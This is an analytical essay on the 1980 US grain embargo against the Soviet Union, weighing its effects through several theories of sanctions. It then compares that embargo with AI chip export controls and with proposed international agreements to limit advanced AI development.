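*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), the best-known attempt to score the case, examines 174 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 2000. It rates each outcome from 1 (failure) to 4 (success), rates the contribution of the sanctions on a similar scale, and multiplies the two. A score of 9 or more counts as a success. The American sanctions over Afghanistan, which include the technology controls as well as the grain embargo, scored 2 because the outcome was a failure and the sanctions made little or no contribution to it.

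The score would still be low if Carter's real aim was to stop further Soviet moves toward the Persian Gulf. Even if the outcome then deserves a 4 because no such moves came, the total rises only to 8, since the sanctions' contribution is still 2. To call the case a success, one would have to show that the sanctions held Moscow back, and nobody has shown this.

Other cases also suggest that withdrawal was a very ambitious goal. Hufbauer and colleagues found 19 attempts to disrupt a military adventure, of which 4 succeeded, none of them after the 1960s. In those four cases the economy of the country or countries imposing sanctions was 7 to 153 times as large as the target's. The American economy was only about twice the size of the Soviet one, and the United States accounted for about 3.5 percent of Soviet trade. They also point out that enemies are harder to coerce than friends, because a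 government may fear for its reputation if it gives in to a rival.

Their scoring leaves out presidents' domestic political aims, which they think are usually met as soon as a government announces sanctions. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that optimists about sanctions cite the study's 34 percent success rate because it is higher than sceptics had claimed, while sceptics question how the study measured success. For the grain embargo, the score settles little beyond whether it coerced the Soviet Union.

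### Punishment

Nossal (1989) asked why governments keep imposing sanctions that scholars consider ineffective, and suggested treating sanctions as a form of punishment. A government that wants to punish can succeed even if the offender never reforms, so the test is whether the sanctions hurt the target.

The embargo did cost the Soviet Union money, though estimates of how much vary widely. Hufbauer and colleagues put the cost at $525 million, about $2 a person, or 0.04 percent of Soviet national product. The Heritage Foundation cited testimony from American intelligence sources that Moscow had spent at least $1 billion more on grain than American supplies would have cost.

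The higher figure is hard to reconcile with prices at the time. The Soviet Union imported about 19 million tons from other suppliers in the agreement year, so an extra $1 billion implies an average premium of about $52 a ton. Cochrane recorded American prices of about $104 a ton for corn and $162 for wheat just before the embargo. If the Soviet Union had paid a 25 percent premium on every ton, as it did for Argentine corn at the peak, it would have spent an extra $500 million to $780 million. Heritage also reported that Argentina received almost 25 cents more than the American price, which is only about $10 a ton if it means 25 cents a bushel. Freight on smaller ships and longer routes could explain some of the gap, but $1 billion is probably near the upper limit for grain.

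These sums exclude the extra meat the Soviet Union bought abroad and the discomfort at home. Cochrane quoted a magazine report that strikes had drawn attention to acute shortages of meat and dairy products. According to the report, the harvest, food shipments to Soviet allies and the embargo had all contributed to the shortages.

Critics reply that the United States spent more on the embargo than it cost the Soviet Union. Estimates of the US government's gross cost run from $2.2 billion to about $3 billion, more than any estimate of the Soviet loss. But the comparison is misleading, because much of the American money went from taxpayers to farmers, and the government recovered some of it by reselling the grain. The Soviet Union's extra spending went to foreigners, in currency it also needed for machinery. The penalty was real but light, and it fell on Soviet shoppers more than on the leaders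 who had ordered the invasion.

### Denial, and why food power is weak

Robert Paarlberg, a political scientist at Wellesley College, made the most influential case against using food as a weapon. In *Lessons of the grain embargo* (1980), which the New York Times excerpted that September, he compared food power to a chain with three links and argued that the whole effort fails if any link breaks. First, officials must control their own country's exports, despite farmers and traders who want to sell. Second, they must stop other countries from filling the gap. Third, the fall in imports must hurt the target in a way that produces the desired result.

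Paarlberg acknowledged that conditions in January 1980 were unusually good for the embargo, because Moscow was counting on American grain after a bad harvest and other exporters were less able than usual to supply the Soviets. He wrote that the first link held for several months, at a growing cost to taxpayers, while the second was already breaking. He thought the third would probably have broken too.

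In the embargo's first year, replacement supplies and Soviet reserves made up for most of the 17 million tons of grain that Washington withheld. The grain fed to Soviet animals fell by only about 2 million tons, about an eighth of the amount withheld.

These figures support Paarlberg on denial, but they also show a weakness in his comparison to a chain, which either holds or breaks. Each stage of the embargo let some of the pressure through. Some of the shortage was also only postponed, because the government would have to refill its reserves.

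An April 1981 opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor argued that the embargo's lasting effect could have been much larger. Soviet harvests were unstable, with output falling 30 percent in 1975 and rising 63 percent in 1976, and the country had come to rely on American grain to make up shortfalls. Without it, the Soviet Union would have had to invest heavily in farming, partly at the expense of its armed forces. This argument depends on the United States being the only country that could make up the shortfalls. By 1981 Moscow had a five-year contract with Argentina and was negotiating others, so it needed to spend less on its own farms than the piece supposed. Cochrane observed in late 1980 that the embargo had not noticeably hampered the war in Afghanistan.

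### Signalling, and the defence of the embargo

David Baldwin, a political scientist, gave the fullest defence of the embargo in *Economic Statecraft* (1985). He argued that success is a matter of degree and depends on how hard the task is and what else a government could have done. On this view, the United States needed in January 1980 to convince Moscow and others, without risking a war, that it took the invasion of Afghanistan seriously. A diplomatic protest would have proved little because it required almost no sacrifice, while a military response in Afghanistan would have been far more dangerous. The embargo was more believable because it cost the United States a good deal, so Baldwin saw the harm to American farmers as part of the reason it worked.

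Cochrane reached a similar judgment while the embargo was still in force. He sorted its effects into positive, neutral and negative, and said he could not add them up because they were as different as "horses and bananas." He still gave the policy "passing, if not high, marks" as a way to show disapproval, and thought it better than sabre-rattling.

This defence has two weaknesses. If cost makes a signal credible, then almost any expensive failure can pass for a successful signal, so the argument needs evidence that the audience drew the intended conclusion. The defence also depends heavily on which alternatives Baldwin lists. Carter was already restricting technology, delaying the SALT II treaty and preparing an Olympic boycott, so the useful comparison is between that package with and without the grain embargo. Harold Brown's view that little would be left without grain and the Olympics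 supports Baldwin, but the smaller cut that Mondale proposed might have sent much the same message for less money.

Adlai Stevenson, a Democratic senator from Illinois, suggested another alternative. The Heritage Foundation reported that he wanted a government agency to handle all grain sales to Moscow and raise the price whenever Soviet conduct threatened American security. The surcharge would have brought in money instead of losing it. Heritage objected that Soviet buyers would go elsewhere, as they had under the embargo. That is a good argument against a high surcharge. A small one would still have shown displeasure, but its low cost to the United States would have been a drawback for Baldwin's purposes.

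### What allies and voters took from it

*When Signals Matter* (2023), a paper in a Dartmouth journal, uses the embargo to examine signals to the target, the sender's allies and the sender's own public. The distinction is useful because the embargo did better with some of these audiences than others, and its standing with each changed over time.

Allied governments responded at first, and three of the four other big exporters made pledges within eight days of the announcement. Japan bought more American grain than usual, which Heritage described as a gesture of support. Hufbauer and colleagues rated international cooperation over Afghanistan at 3 out of 4, higher than the embargo's reputation suggests.

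Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) argues that governments are more likely to join sanctions when the leading country visibly accepts costs of its own and when an international institution organises the effort. The leader's costs show that it will not quietly drop the policy and leave its partners exposed, and the institution gives members a reason to keep their word. The grain embargo met only the first condition. The Western allies coordinated limits on technology sales to communist countries through a committee, CoCom, but had nothing like it for grain. The January pledges set no tonnages or penalties.

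The vague pledges also weakened the embargo from the American side. In June 1980 Dale Hathaway, an Agriculture Department official, explained to senators why the government was again letting American companies sell foreign grain to the Soviet Union. According to Heritage's summary of his reasons, the other exporters had promised to hold their sales to "normal" levels, and they complained that American companies, which usually shipped much of their grain, were not carrying even that much. Washington gave way because its partners' pledges allowed them to keep selling.

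Commercial interest explains much of this without Martin's theory. Argentina stood to gain much from refusing to join, and Western European business leaders doubted the whole policy. Giovanni Agnelli, Fiat's chairman, warned that mistakes in relations with Moscow had become more dangerous, according to a July 1980 New York Times column. A formal grain committee might have kept Canada in the embargo longer, but it probably would not have brought Argentina in.

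American voters supported the embargo in January, but by the autumn many farm-state politicians had turned against it. In late September the Senate voted to block money for enforcing it, after first rejecting the proposal by a single vote. Jody Powell, Carter's press secretary, suggested that the Soviet embassy would welcome the vote. Stevenson disliked the embargo but opposed ending it this way because it would "humiliate the nation." The House had already rejected similar proposals, and Congress dropped the Senate's version.

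The quarrel over the embargo was mostly about who should pay for it. In October Reagan attacked the embargo for singling out farmers, but said that stopping all trade with the Soviet Union would be a "very viable option" if Moscow made a move in the Persian Gulf. He thought farmers would be the first to volunteer for that. A close observer of the campaign in Moscow could have concluded that Americans opposed the grain embargo but had not become tolerant of Soviet expansion.

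### What Soviet leaders made of it

Soviet leaders had expected an invasion of Afghanistan to damage relations with the West. The declassified minutes of Politburo meetings in March 1979 record Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, arguing against sending troops because it would throw away much of what détente had achieved, including the SALT II treaty. The leadership sent them anyway in December. By then the treaty was in trouble in the US Senate and NATO had decided to place new missiles in Europe, so Moscow had less to lose.

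Brezhnev responded to the embargo in a *Pravda* interview in mid-January 1980, saying that the Americans had proved unreliable partners and promising that Soviet citizens would not go short of bread. Bread had never been at risk, since most of the withheld grain was feed. The charge of unreliability was propaganda, but Soviet negotiators also acted on it. They signed long-term contracts with other suppliers, and in 1983 they got the shortage clause removed from the American agreement.

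Two former KGB officers who had secretly worked for Western intelligence, Oleg Gordievsky and Boris Yuzhin, said that the KGB abhorred Carter's sanctions, according to WordDisk's *United States grain embargo against the Soviet Union*. This is weak evidence, since it is second-hand and the KGB's dislike of the sanctions doesn't show that the Soviet Union changed course because of them.

Better evidence comes from after the embargo. On 10 December 1981, three days before the Polish government declared martial law, the Politburo discussed sending troops into Poland. The minutes record that Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, opposed it even if the Solidarity movement took power. One of his reasons was that Western countries had already agreed on economic and political sanctions, which would be very burdensome for the Soviet Union.

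Andropov's remark gives some support to Baldwin's argument that sanctions can work by affecting the next decision. It also suggests that Haig's fear about lifting the embargo was exaggerated, because Andropov still expected the West to act eight months after Reagan lifted it for nothing in return. But he was talking about joint Western sanctions, not American grain, and he had other reasons to avoid a second occupation, including the war in Afghanistan. The embargo may have made the Western threat over Poland a little more believable, but it is impossible to say how much.

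After the embargo was lifted, Reagan left grain sales alone when he punished Moscow over Poland at the end of 1981, and Congress was making farm embargoes harder to impose. Soviet leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington might restrict pipeline equipment or technology again, but that pressure from American farmers made another grain embargo unlikely.

### Would a total embargo have worked?

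The Heritage Foundation thought food was a strong weapon that Carter had used too weakly. Bryan argued that food could be used as a weapon only once, because the target would find other suppliers within two or three years, so Washington should have used it at full strength. She wanted to stop the remaining 8 million tons as well, and to restrict sales to Eastern Europe so that grain could not reach the Soviet Union that way. She also wanted Washington to put real pressure on the other exporters. Argentina would have to choose between selling grain to Moscow and receiving credits from the International Monetary Fund, and Australia between extra grain sales and American military spare parts.

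The second year of the embargo supports her point about timing. But a complete American embargo in January 1980 would have added little at first, because all but about 3 million of the 8 million tons had already left American ports. Stopping the rest would have broken the 1975 agreement and given substance to Brezhnev's complaint.

The threats to other exporters were also weaker than they looked. Years of American opposition to international loans to Argentina had not made it more cooperative, and Washington did not control the International Monetary Fund alone. Withholding spare parts from Australia would have meant punishing an ally when the aim was to show Moscow a united alliance.

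The table shows estimates of what stricter embargoes could have achieved if they had worked perfectly. The estimates use two rates the CIA gave in March 1980. Each million tons of lost grain cuts meat output by 40,000 tons if farms stretch other feed, and by about 74,000 tons if they cannot. The percentages are the lost meat as a share of the 15.6 million tons the CIA expected in 1980 without an embargo.

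| Embargo | Grain lost, million tons | Loss of meat output |
|---|---|---|
| The actual embargo | 8.4 | 2 to 4% |
| The same, plus the last 3 million American tons, with no further replacement | 11.4 | 3 to 5% |
| All remaining American grain, with no replacement from anyone | 20.5 | 5 to 10% |
| No grain from any country for a full year | 36 | 9 to 17% |

The last row is close to the 20 percent fall in meat consumption that one CIA study reportedly forecast, but no government proposed anything like it. The third row is the most that Bryan's plan could have achieved in the first year. That would have hurt the Soviet Union, where meat shortages had political consequences, as strikes in neighbouring Poland showed that summer. Moscow could still have imported more meat, unless the exporters had also agreed to restrict meat sales.

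Hufbauer and colleagues are sceptical of claims that a sanction would have worked if other countries had joined. They think attempts to seal off a target completely may be doomed, and that cooperation often matters more for its moral weight than for the trade it stops. For a sanction to succeed, they argue, defying the sender must hurt the target more than giving in. For Soviet leaders, giving in meant abandoning a communist government on their own border under American pressure.

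After the 1975 harvest failed, Soviet farms fed animals about 18 million tons less grain, close to the figure in the third row of the table, yet Moscow still refused the oil discount that Ford's negotiators demanded that October. Soviet leaders had become less willing to cut their herds by 1980, so a total embargo might have troubled them more than the 1975 harvest had. But a government that would not lower its oil price during that shortage was unlikely to give up Afghanistan.

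## What the grain cases imply for trade pressure behind AI restraint

Grain gave the United States little leverage over the Soviet Union, partly because other countries sold it and the Soviet Union grew most of its own. Some writers on AI policy fear that developers will build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. They want governments to sell the specialised chips used to train advanced AI models only to countries that accept limits on AI development. Companies need thousands of these chips to train such models, and the chips have far fewer sellers than grain.

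The plans take their precedents mainly from nuclear treaties and Cold War technology controls. The comparisons with grain below are inferences from the two histories.

### Two plans for putting chips behind an agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under Belfield's agreement, member governments would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that a new, similar agency for AI had found compliant. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again.

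His plan would first give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owner in a register, which could start with reports from only six companies. Auditors would then check the records, and manufacturers would add security features to the chips. Governments would withhold chips from outsiders only at the last stage. The rules would affect little ordinary trade, since Belfield and his colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are of this kind.

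*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes much further. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The draft treaty would have the United States and China jointly lead a halt to progress toward AI that far exceeds human ability. It would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Members would also have to keep every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, at sites open to inspectors.

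The draft treats three kinds of goods differently:

| Goods | Sales to members | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the United States and China both agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation |

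The rules on equipment are stricter because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while a chip factory can keep producing for much longer. Without the stricter rules, a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave. The treaty's governing council could also cap the number of chips made each year, so that nobody could build up a large surplus.

A member accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions," which include sabotage and air strikes. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions and other peaceful measures would come before force. A government that used force would have to say publicly what would make it stop, but the draft has no such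 rule for sanctions. Members could therefore impose sanctions with no stated condition for lifting them, as was always the case with Carter's embargo.

Both plans have an advantage the grain embargo lacked. American corn did not help Soviet troops hold Kabul, so withholding it could affect the war only by changing minds in Moscow. Chips are the main material for the activity these agreements would limit, so refusing to sell them slows a country down even if its government never gives in.

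### What the present American controls are for

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, to keep China behind in technology with military uses. Washington did not offer to lift the controls if China accepted limits on AI. Belfield pointed out in 2024 that his proposed agreement, unlike the American rules, would give Beijing a way to regain access. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes chip controls for another reason, to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Between great powers, it relies on each side's ability to sabotage the other's AI projects.

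Since 2025 Washington has also used the controls in trade bargaining. In April of that year the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By August it had allowed the sales again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno's 2025 comparison of Cold War and present-day controls. Mastanduno said in the *Texas National Security Review* podcast *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* that Washington had also asked Beijing, in return for the chips, to buy more American soybeans, which Carter had withheld from Moscow to punish the invasion of Afghanistan.

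The Cipher Brief, an online national security publication, reported that the administration decided in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department wrote the change into its licensing rules in January 2026.

These deals suggest that Beijing would give up something to have the chip controls eased, which could help Washington win an AI agreement. But Washington has already traded some of that easing for minerals and money, so it has less to offer in return for inspections. A government that sells a chip for a share of the revenue will also find it harder to argue that the same chip is too dangerous to sell without safeguards.

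### The same questions for grain and chips

| Question | Grain for the Soviet Union, 1980 | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| How many sellers are there? | Five large exporters | One to three companies at many stages of production |
| How fast can others expand? | Within a harvest or two | Over many years, though China is already well under way |
| Can the buyer make its own? | It already grew most of what it used | China can, at lower quality and volume; few others could |
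| Do stocks last? | Reserves covered most of the first year's feed shortage | Chips keep working for years but fall behind newer ones |
| Do allies lose sales? | Yes, if they keep their promises | Yes, and China can retaliate |
| Do home producers object? | Strongly, because they had a surplus | Yes, but they have other eager customers |
| Is there a stated condition for lifting? | No | None in the American controls; both plans offer access in return for compliance |

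The clearest difference between grain and AI chips is the number of sellers. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced ones. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. Belfield counts five governments whose cooperation matters (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) and notes that goods on the international nuclear control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. In a simulation of the 1980 wheat embargo, a ban hurt the Soviet Union only when every exporter and importer cooperated, which was hopeless for wheat but is at least conceivable for chips.

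How quickly other suppliers can replace the withheld goods also matters. Argentina could supply Moscow from its next corn harvest, whereas Belfield describes the chip supply chain as having taken decades and trillions of dollars to build, and takes the high profits of its near-monopolies as a sign that they are hard to compete with.

The five governments would still have to keep acting together, which looks harder than it was in the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno note that trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of the Western allies' total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Washington gave TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their factories in China. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to restrict its exports only "under significant duress."

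China can also retaliate, as it has by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Moscow had no comparable means of retaliating in 1980. Allies that joined the grain embargo lost some sales, but those that join chip controls may lose supplies as well.

American chipmakers have less reason to resist export controls than farmers had to resist the grain embargo. The lost business is large, since Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia's permitted chips for 2023 and 2024. But advanced chips are scarce, and a company that cannot sell to China can usually find another buyer at a good price. In 1980 the US government had to buy millions of tons of grain to support the market. Chip controls need no such programme while the shortage lasts, so they are easier to keep in place. By David Baldwin's reasoning about costly signals, they also show less resolve,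 because the United States gives up less.

Stockpiles also matter differently for chips, because animals eat a ton of corn once, while a chip keeps computing for years. A chip embargo therefore mostly limits growth in computing power. Scher and colleagues accept this, and their draft requires governments to track down existing chips as well as count new ones. Belfield argues that buyers cannot usefully stockpile advanced chips because new generations make them obsolete within a few years or even months, but this is right only about competing at the frontier. Buyers can also stockpile equipment. Washington announced its controls before its partners did, and Chinese firms used the gap to buy lithography machines and chemicals as well as chips.

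### Smuggling, renting and building

Chips are much easier to smuggle than grain, and little American grain seems to have reached the Soviet Union by indirect routes in 1980. Investigative journalists have reported that $1 billion of Nvidia chips were smuggled into China during Trump's second term, according to Lind and Mastanduno. The Cipher Brief describes one ring that bought $390 million of servers containing banned Nvidia processors and sent them to China through Malaysia. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, used shell companies to get TSMC to make about 2 million components for it.

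But officials can identify an individual chip, which they could not do with a ton of corn in Rotterdam. One method is to send the chip a coded challenge and time its reply. If the reply takes too long, the chip is farther away than its owner claims. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that such checks could reduce smuggling to negligible levels, and that Nvidia has reportedly built the technology.

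Finding a chip is easier than proving what it is being used for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 technical methods for monitoring or restricting chips by how ready they are for use. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but the methods a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters on chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

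Chinese firms can also rent computing power abroad without importing chips, much as the Soviet Union made up for missing feed grain in 1980 by importing meat. Lind and Mastanduno describe as a first step toward closing this loophole the 2024 guidelines under which Washington expected cloud companies to monitor and report their foreign customers' names and internet addresses. They also quote the industry analyst Gregory Allen, who doubted that officials could keep up, because companies look for legal loopholes every day while the government had updated its rules about once a year.

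The greatest difference from grain is the buyer's ability to make the product itself. The Soviet Union replaced American corn mainly by buying from other countries, and its farms stayed inefficient, whereas China is building its own chip industry. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, has made 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips without ASML's most advanced machines, although a smaller share of them work and TSMC was already producing at 3 nanometres. A smaller number means finer circuits and usually better performance. The Chinese government has committed well over $150 billion to the industry for 2014 to 2030.

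Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in February 2025 that a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies would make the country over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip industry by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that this was not credible for the most advanced chips, because Chinese firms still cannot build the necessary machines. The target might be achievable for older chips.

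Chinese companies also make do with weaker chips. An expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Substituting them is expensive but possible, much as Soviet farms could feed wheat to pigs when they ran short of corn.

### What Cold War technology controls achieved

The longest test of this kind of policy began in 1949, when the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its members met in Paris and agreed on lists of technologies with military uses that none of them would sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty behind it, but it lasted 45 years, while the grain embargo lasted less than 16 months. Lind and Mastanduno draw three discouraging lessons from it.

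The first lesson of the grain cases is that export control lists grow. After the invasion of Afghanistan, American politicians were outraged that Soviet troops had driven in on trucks built at a plant with Western equipment. Washington then pressed its allies to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The Biden administration promised to put a "high fence" around a "small yard" of technologies, but it expanded the set of restricted technologies several times in three years.

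Target countries also get around export controls. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working to acquire Western technology. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools that it used to make quieter submarine propellers. American defence officials estimated that the US lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

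Enforcing trade restrictions then divides the allies. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, Ronald Reagan tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore him. That marketing year, American companies sold the Soviet Union about 15 million tons of grain, so Reagan was asking Europeans for a sacrifice he had just excused American farmers from making.

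Other writers judge CoCom more favorably. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that it broadly worked, despite the smuggling, because other countries took part. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, thought it had "probably" been an important constraint on Soviet military technology. All of them agree that much of the damage to the Soviet economy was self-inflicted. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to get the same IBM computer. China wastes some of its chips too, but its companies are far better at using foreign technology than Soviet enterprises were.

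James Lewis, who helped negotiate CoCom's looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, thinks such controls mostly hurt the country that imposes them. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, he writes that American toolmakers went out of business after Washington tightened controls on machine tools following the submarine affair, and that the European Union subsidised its own makers of satellite components after Washington blocked satellite exports. American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 percent between 1998 and 2005, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Lewis also cites Washington's refusal to sell drones to Turkey, which then built its own.

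Lewis's examples show that buyers and rival sellers respond to controls, but not how much of each change the controls caused. American farm exports also fell in the 1980s, more because of the strong dollar and foreign debt than because of the embargo. China had been investing heavily in chips since 2014, eight years before the broad American restrictions. Controls probably made Beijing spend faster and made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, but China would have wanted its own industry anyway.

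Lewis is also less hostile to controls than his CEPA article suggests. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, he wrote that blocking chipmaking equipment had set China back years, while blocking chips had only sped up its efforts to make them. He recommended selling the chips and withholding the equipment. Sanders defends the chip controls too, but considers the equipment restrictions the most important. The draft by Scher and colleagues likewise makes equipment harder to buy than chips, even for members.

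Defenders of the present controls claim only that the controls buy time. Rasser and Sanders argue that training the most advanced models still takes enormous computing power, and that efficient methods let Chinese firms follow the leaders but not overtake them. Tests in July 2026 support the claim that Chinese firms can follow. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack against a company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. After almost four years of controls, China was behind but still competing, and it is hard to know how much closer it would have been without them.

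Mastanduno, too, told the *Texas National Security Review* that controls are worth having if governments keep the list short and expect only a modest benefit. The two camps agree that controls can delay China, and disagree mainly about how long the delay lasts and whether the Chinese industry that develops in response cancels it out. For AI restraint, though, how the delay is used matters more. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped developing advanced AI on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A delay makes people safer only if the leading country slows down too, or if governments use the time to reach an agreement.

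### Assured supply or withdrawal

Another way to use trade is to guarantee supply. Ford's 1975 grain agreement protected sales of 8 million tons a year to the Soviet Union, and Carter honoured it even after the invasion of Afghanistan. A similar agreement for chips would guarantee a country a certain quantity for several years, as long as it kept them at declared sites and let inspectors in.

Assured supply has an advantage over a threat to cut it off because it weakens China's case for spending billions on a domestic chip industry and puts inspectors next to the chips. Lewis wrote in his CSIS article that Chinese manufacturers would still prefer to buy American chips because they were better. On this view, withholding the chips gives up a source of influence. Henry Kissinger made a similar argument about trade in 1974.

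Rasser thinks this underestimates Chinese policy. Beijing has wanted independence for decades, he argues, and no supplier could keep it dependent indefinitely. His view is consistent with Beijing's response to the H200, which it reportedly discouraged state-linked firms from using even though American officials had agreed to the sales. The Soviet Union, in contrast, went back to buying large amounts of American grain as soon as Reagan lifted the embargo. Grain is bought for one season, and relying on American grain in 1981 did not stop Moscow from buying elsewhere in 1982. A company that builds its software and data centres around one supplier's chips is taking a much longer risk.

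Chips are also more dangerous to sell than grain, because the Soviet Union fed the corn it bought to livestock, while chips sold without effective inspection could train the AI systems that the agreement forbids. An assured supply of chips is therefore only as safe as the monitoring, and the monitoring technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues would fill the gap with human inspectors and cameras, and would have members switch off any chips that could not be checked.

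Buyers would also need protection from the seller. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, and they recommend negotiated guarantees of access. They are writing about allies' access to AI models, but a rival deciding whether to rely on American chips would have even more reason to ask for such guarantees.

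The draft treaty does not guarantee its members a supply of chips. It presumes approval for chip sales between members, but its technical body must clear every transfer, and the United States and China can each veto that body's decisions. A member could sign, accept inspections and still be denied chips because of an unrelated quarrel with Washington or Beijing. The 1975 grain agreement protected a fixed quantity from that kind of interference, and Congress later protected existing farm contracts for 270 days. A chip agreement could similarly set aside a quantity that no government could block unless inspectors had found a breach.

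Withdrawal could still serve as the penalty for such a breach. It would work best against countries with money and ambition but no chip industry, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which Belfield expects to resent any limits on their access. They could not buy the best chips elsewhere, and joining would be a far smaller concession for them than leaving Afghanistan would have been for Moscow. Withdrawal would be much weaker against China, because China can make its own chips and its leaders regard AI as essential to national power.

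China's position also affects how well the threat would work on other countries. If Huawei can eventually export good AI chips in large numbers, a country that Washington cuts off could buy from China, as Moscow bought corn from Argentina. Including China as a partner in the agreement, as Scher and colleagues propose, would close off that supply, while treating it only as a target would give it both a reason to sell to the countries the agreement shuts out and a market for its chips.
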